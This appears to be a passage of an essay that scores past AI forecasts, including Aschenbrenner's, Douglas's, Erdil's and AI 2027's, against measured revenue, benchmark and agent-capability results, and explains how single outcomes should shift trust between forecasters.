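Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast assumed that AI companies would take in $10 billion a year by the end of 2024 and that this would double every six months. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outside scorecard with the same title as his essay series, found revenue well behind, at about $60 billion in March 2026 by its most generous figure. But in the third quarter Anthropic alone reached an annual rate of $68 billion. Adding the scorecard's spring figure of $25 billion for OpenAI makes $93 billion, not counting OpenAI's later growth or any other company. If Aschenbrenner meant a single company, Anthropic would have to grow by 47% again in the fourth quarter to reach $100 billion.

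He was less accurate about how businesses would use AI before AGI. He thought intermediate models took so much work to integrate that many firms wouldn't do it before the arrival of agents that could join a business like a new colleague. For the same reason, he was "so bearish" on start-ups that built products around other companies' models. But businesses have spent tens of billions of dollars on models that can't yet replace a colleague, and Cursor, a heavily used code editor, began as such a start-up.

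The scorecard lists the prediction of AGI by 2027 as "Open" because no AI had yet shown it could carry out research from start to finish by itself. His deadline for an AI remote worker is the end of 2028, and the best agent now matches paid freelancers on about two projects in five.

### What counts as a day's engineering work

Douglas predicted that sometime between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would be able to do a junior engineer's day of work, or "a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work". Agents met the second, easier version at the start of that window. On METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a professional just under five hours.

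Whether agents can do a full day's work depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy to check than for METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random inside AI companies. A model with a five-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would therefore manage about 100 hours on the easily checked tasks but only about two on typical company work.

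Douglas was right by a wide margin about one kind of engineering and perhaps slightly early about the other. The gap supports his explanation that models do best where they get clear feedback. The gap surprised Redwood's researcher, who had expected a factor of about four.

### What the sceptics risked

People with long timelines made fewer predictions that can be checked yet. Of those in the table, only Erdil's prediction about an agent booking a flight has a deadline before 2027. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 showed it booking a trip on Expedia, so a successful booking was possible. But researchers still complained later that year that models couldn't book flights, and Erdil hadn't said how reliable the agent had to be.

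Erdil had also cited Claude getting stuck in Pokémon's Mount Moon as a sign that models would have trouble acting on their knowledge. Claude finished the game thirteen months later. The example no longer supports his argument, but it isn't a failed forecast, because he hadn't predicted that Claude would stay stuck.

Karpathy's forecast runs to about 2035. Chollet took more of a risk by telling Patel what score on his puzzles would change his mind, and he moved his AGI date after o3. Erdil's new forecast about Steam games is also risky, since a single popular game that no AI can finish would prove it wrong.

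### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than the interviews because it makes many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared those predictions with what had happened in 2025. For each measure, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
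|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

In the scenario, the company's value reaches $500 billion about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI took about six and a half months to reach that value, which is roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace.

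Progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace across the different kinds of measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the scenario's descriptions were on schedule, including that of heavily advertised personal assistants that few people use.

The 65% figure depends a good deal on the authors' own choices. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors thought equal weighting was a worse guide and used 65% as their headline figure. Their prediction for METR's time horizons could be graded in two ways, because the curve they published in 2025 contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve predicted and 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted.

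Uplift is the weakest part of the grading, because the authors compared their own estimate with an earlier one they had made. One of them explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that uplift had scored only 17% mostly because the team had changed its mind about how useful AI already was when the scenario began.

In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%. They had more data, but the August range also left out some earlier predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The SWE-bench score was one of the worst misses, so omitting it probably raised the result. Their largest numerical error was on public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no growth in how much people cared about AI. They also marked the scenario's account of mid-2026 as more of a miss. China's government hadn't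 merged the country's AI projects, as far as they could tell, and American companies' security was weaker than in the story.

*AI 2027* was graded by its own authors, who had a reason to be generous, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and an outside check was more favorable than their own. That check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Measured from publication in April, five months of predicted progress had taken six months, about 83% of the predicted pace. However, the check came early and covered what its author called the easiest predictions to verify.

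Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions made at the start of 2025. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench by the end of the year, but it scored 81%, so people who expected an intelligence explosion weren't alone in being too optimistic about this benchmark. Respondents also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn, and *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was more accurate.

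Lifland and Kokotajlo used the grade for 2025 to adjust their dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in chips and staff to slow down, so they moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. 2025 was the easy part of the scenario to predict because AI was contributing little to its own development, so a good grade for that year is weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

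The first evidence on that came in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, AI is speeding up progress by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. This is consistent with a grade of 75%, because the grade measures how far AI has come since April 2025, while METR estimated how fast it is moving now.

### How much one result can show

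Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance of happening before 2029 and another gives it 50%. Someone who had trusted both equally should put 71% of their trust in the second person if the event happens, because the second person gave it 2.5 times the probability the first did. If it doesn't happen, they should put 62% in the first person, who gave that outcome an 80% chance, 1.6 times the second person's 50%. In either case, it would be reasonable to keep listening to both.

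These numbers are close to Erdil's odds, and the odds he thinks Kokotajlo would give, for a software-only intelligence explosion within three years. If no such explosion has happened by the end of 2029, Erdil's forecast will look somewhat better, though Kokotajlo never called the explosion certain.

Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer together. Patel gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to learn a job the way a person does by 2032, and Kokotajlo gives the same chance by 2028. If Patel would have given 25% for 2028, success by then would be twice as likely under Kokotajlo's forecast as under Patel's, and failure would be 1.5 times as likely under Patel's as under Kokotajlo's.

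Several results together can be much stronger evidence than one. If five independent results each favour the same person by 2.5 to 1, together they favour that person by about 98 to 1. In practice results are seldom independent, because one new training method can make several predictions come true at once. A prediction also helps to choose between two people only if they disagree about it. In April 2025 Erdil and Kokotajlo expected much the same from agents over roughly the next year, so an agent successfully booking a flight would have supported both equally.

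The forecasts on which they differ most will take much longer to check. Erdil's 2040 forecast is a median, so it could still be unfulfilled in 2041 without showing that he was wrong. Near-term claims therefore have to provide most of the evidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly argues that Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a date at all, but should also have said what people would see along the way.

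Kokotajlo's forecast of fully automated AI research in 2027 is a near-term claim of this kind. Erdil hasn't published a probability for it. If he gave it 10% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%, a correct forecast would favour Kokotajlo by 5 to 1, and an incorrect one would favour Erdil by 1.8 to 1. They would also need to agree on how to tell whether a company's research is fully automated, and the company would have to let somebody check.
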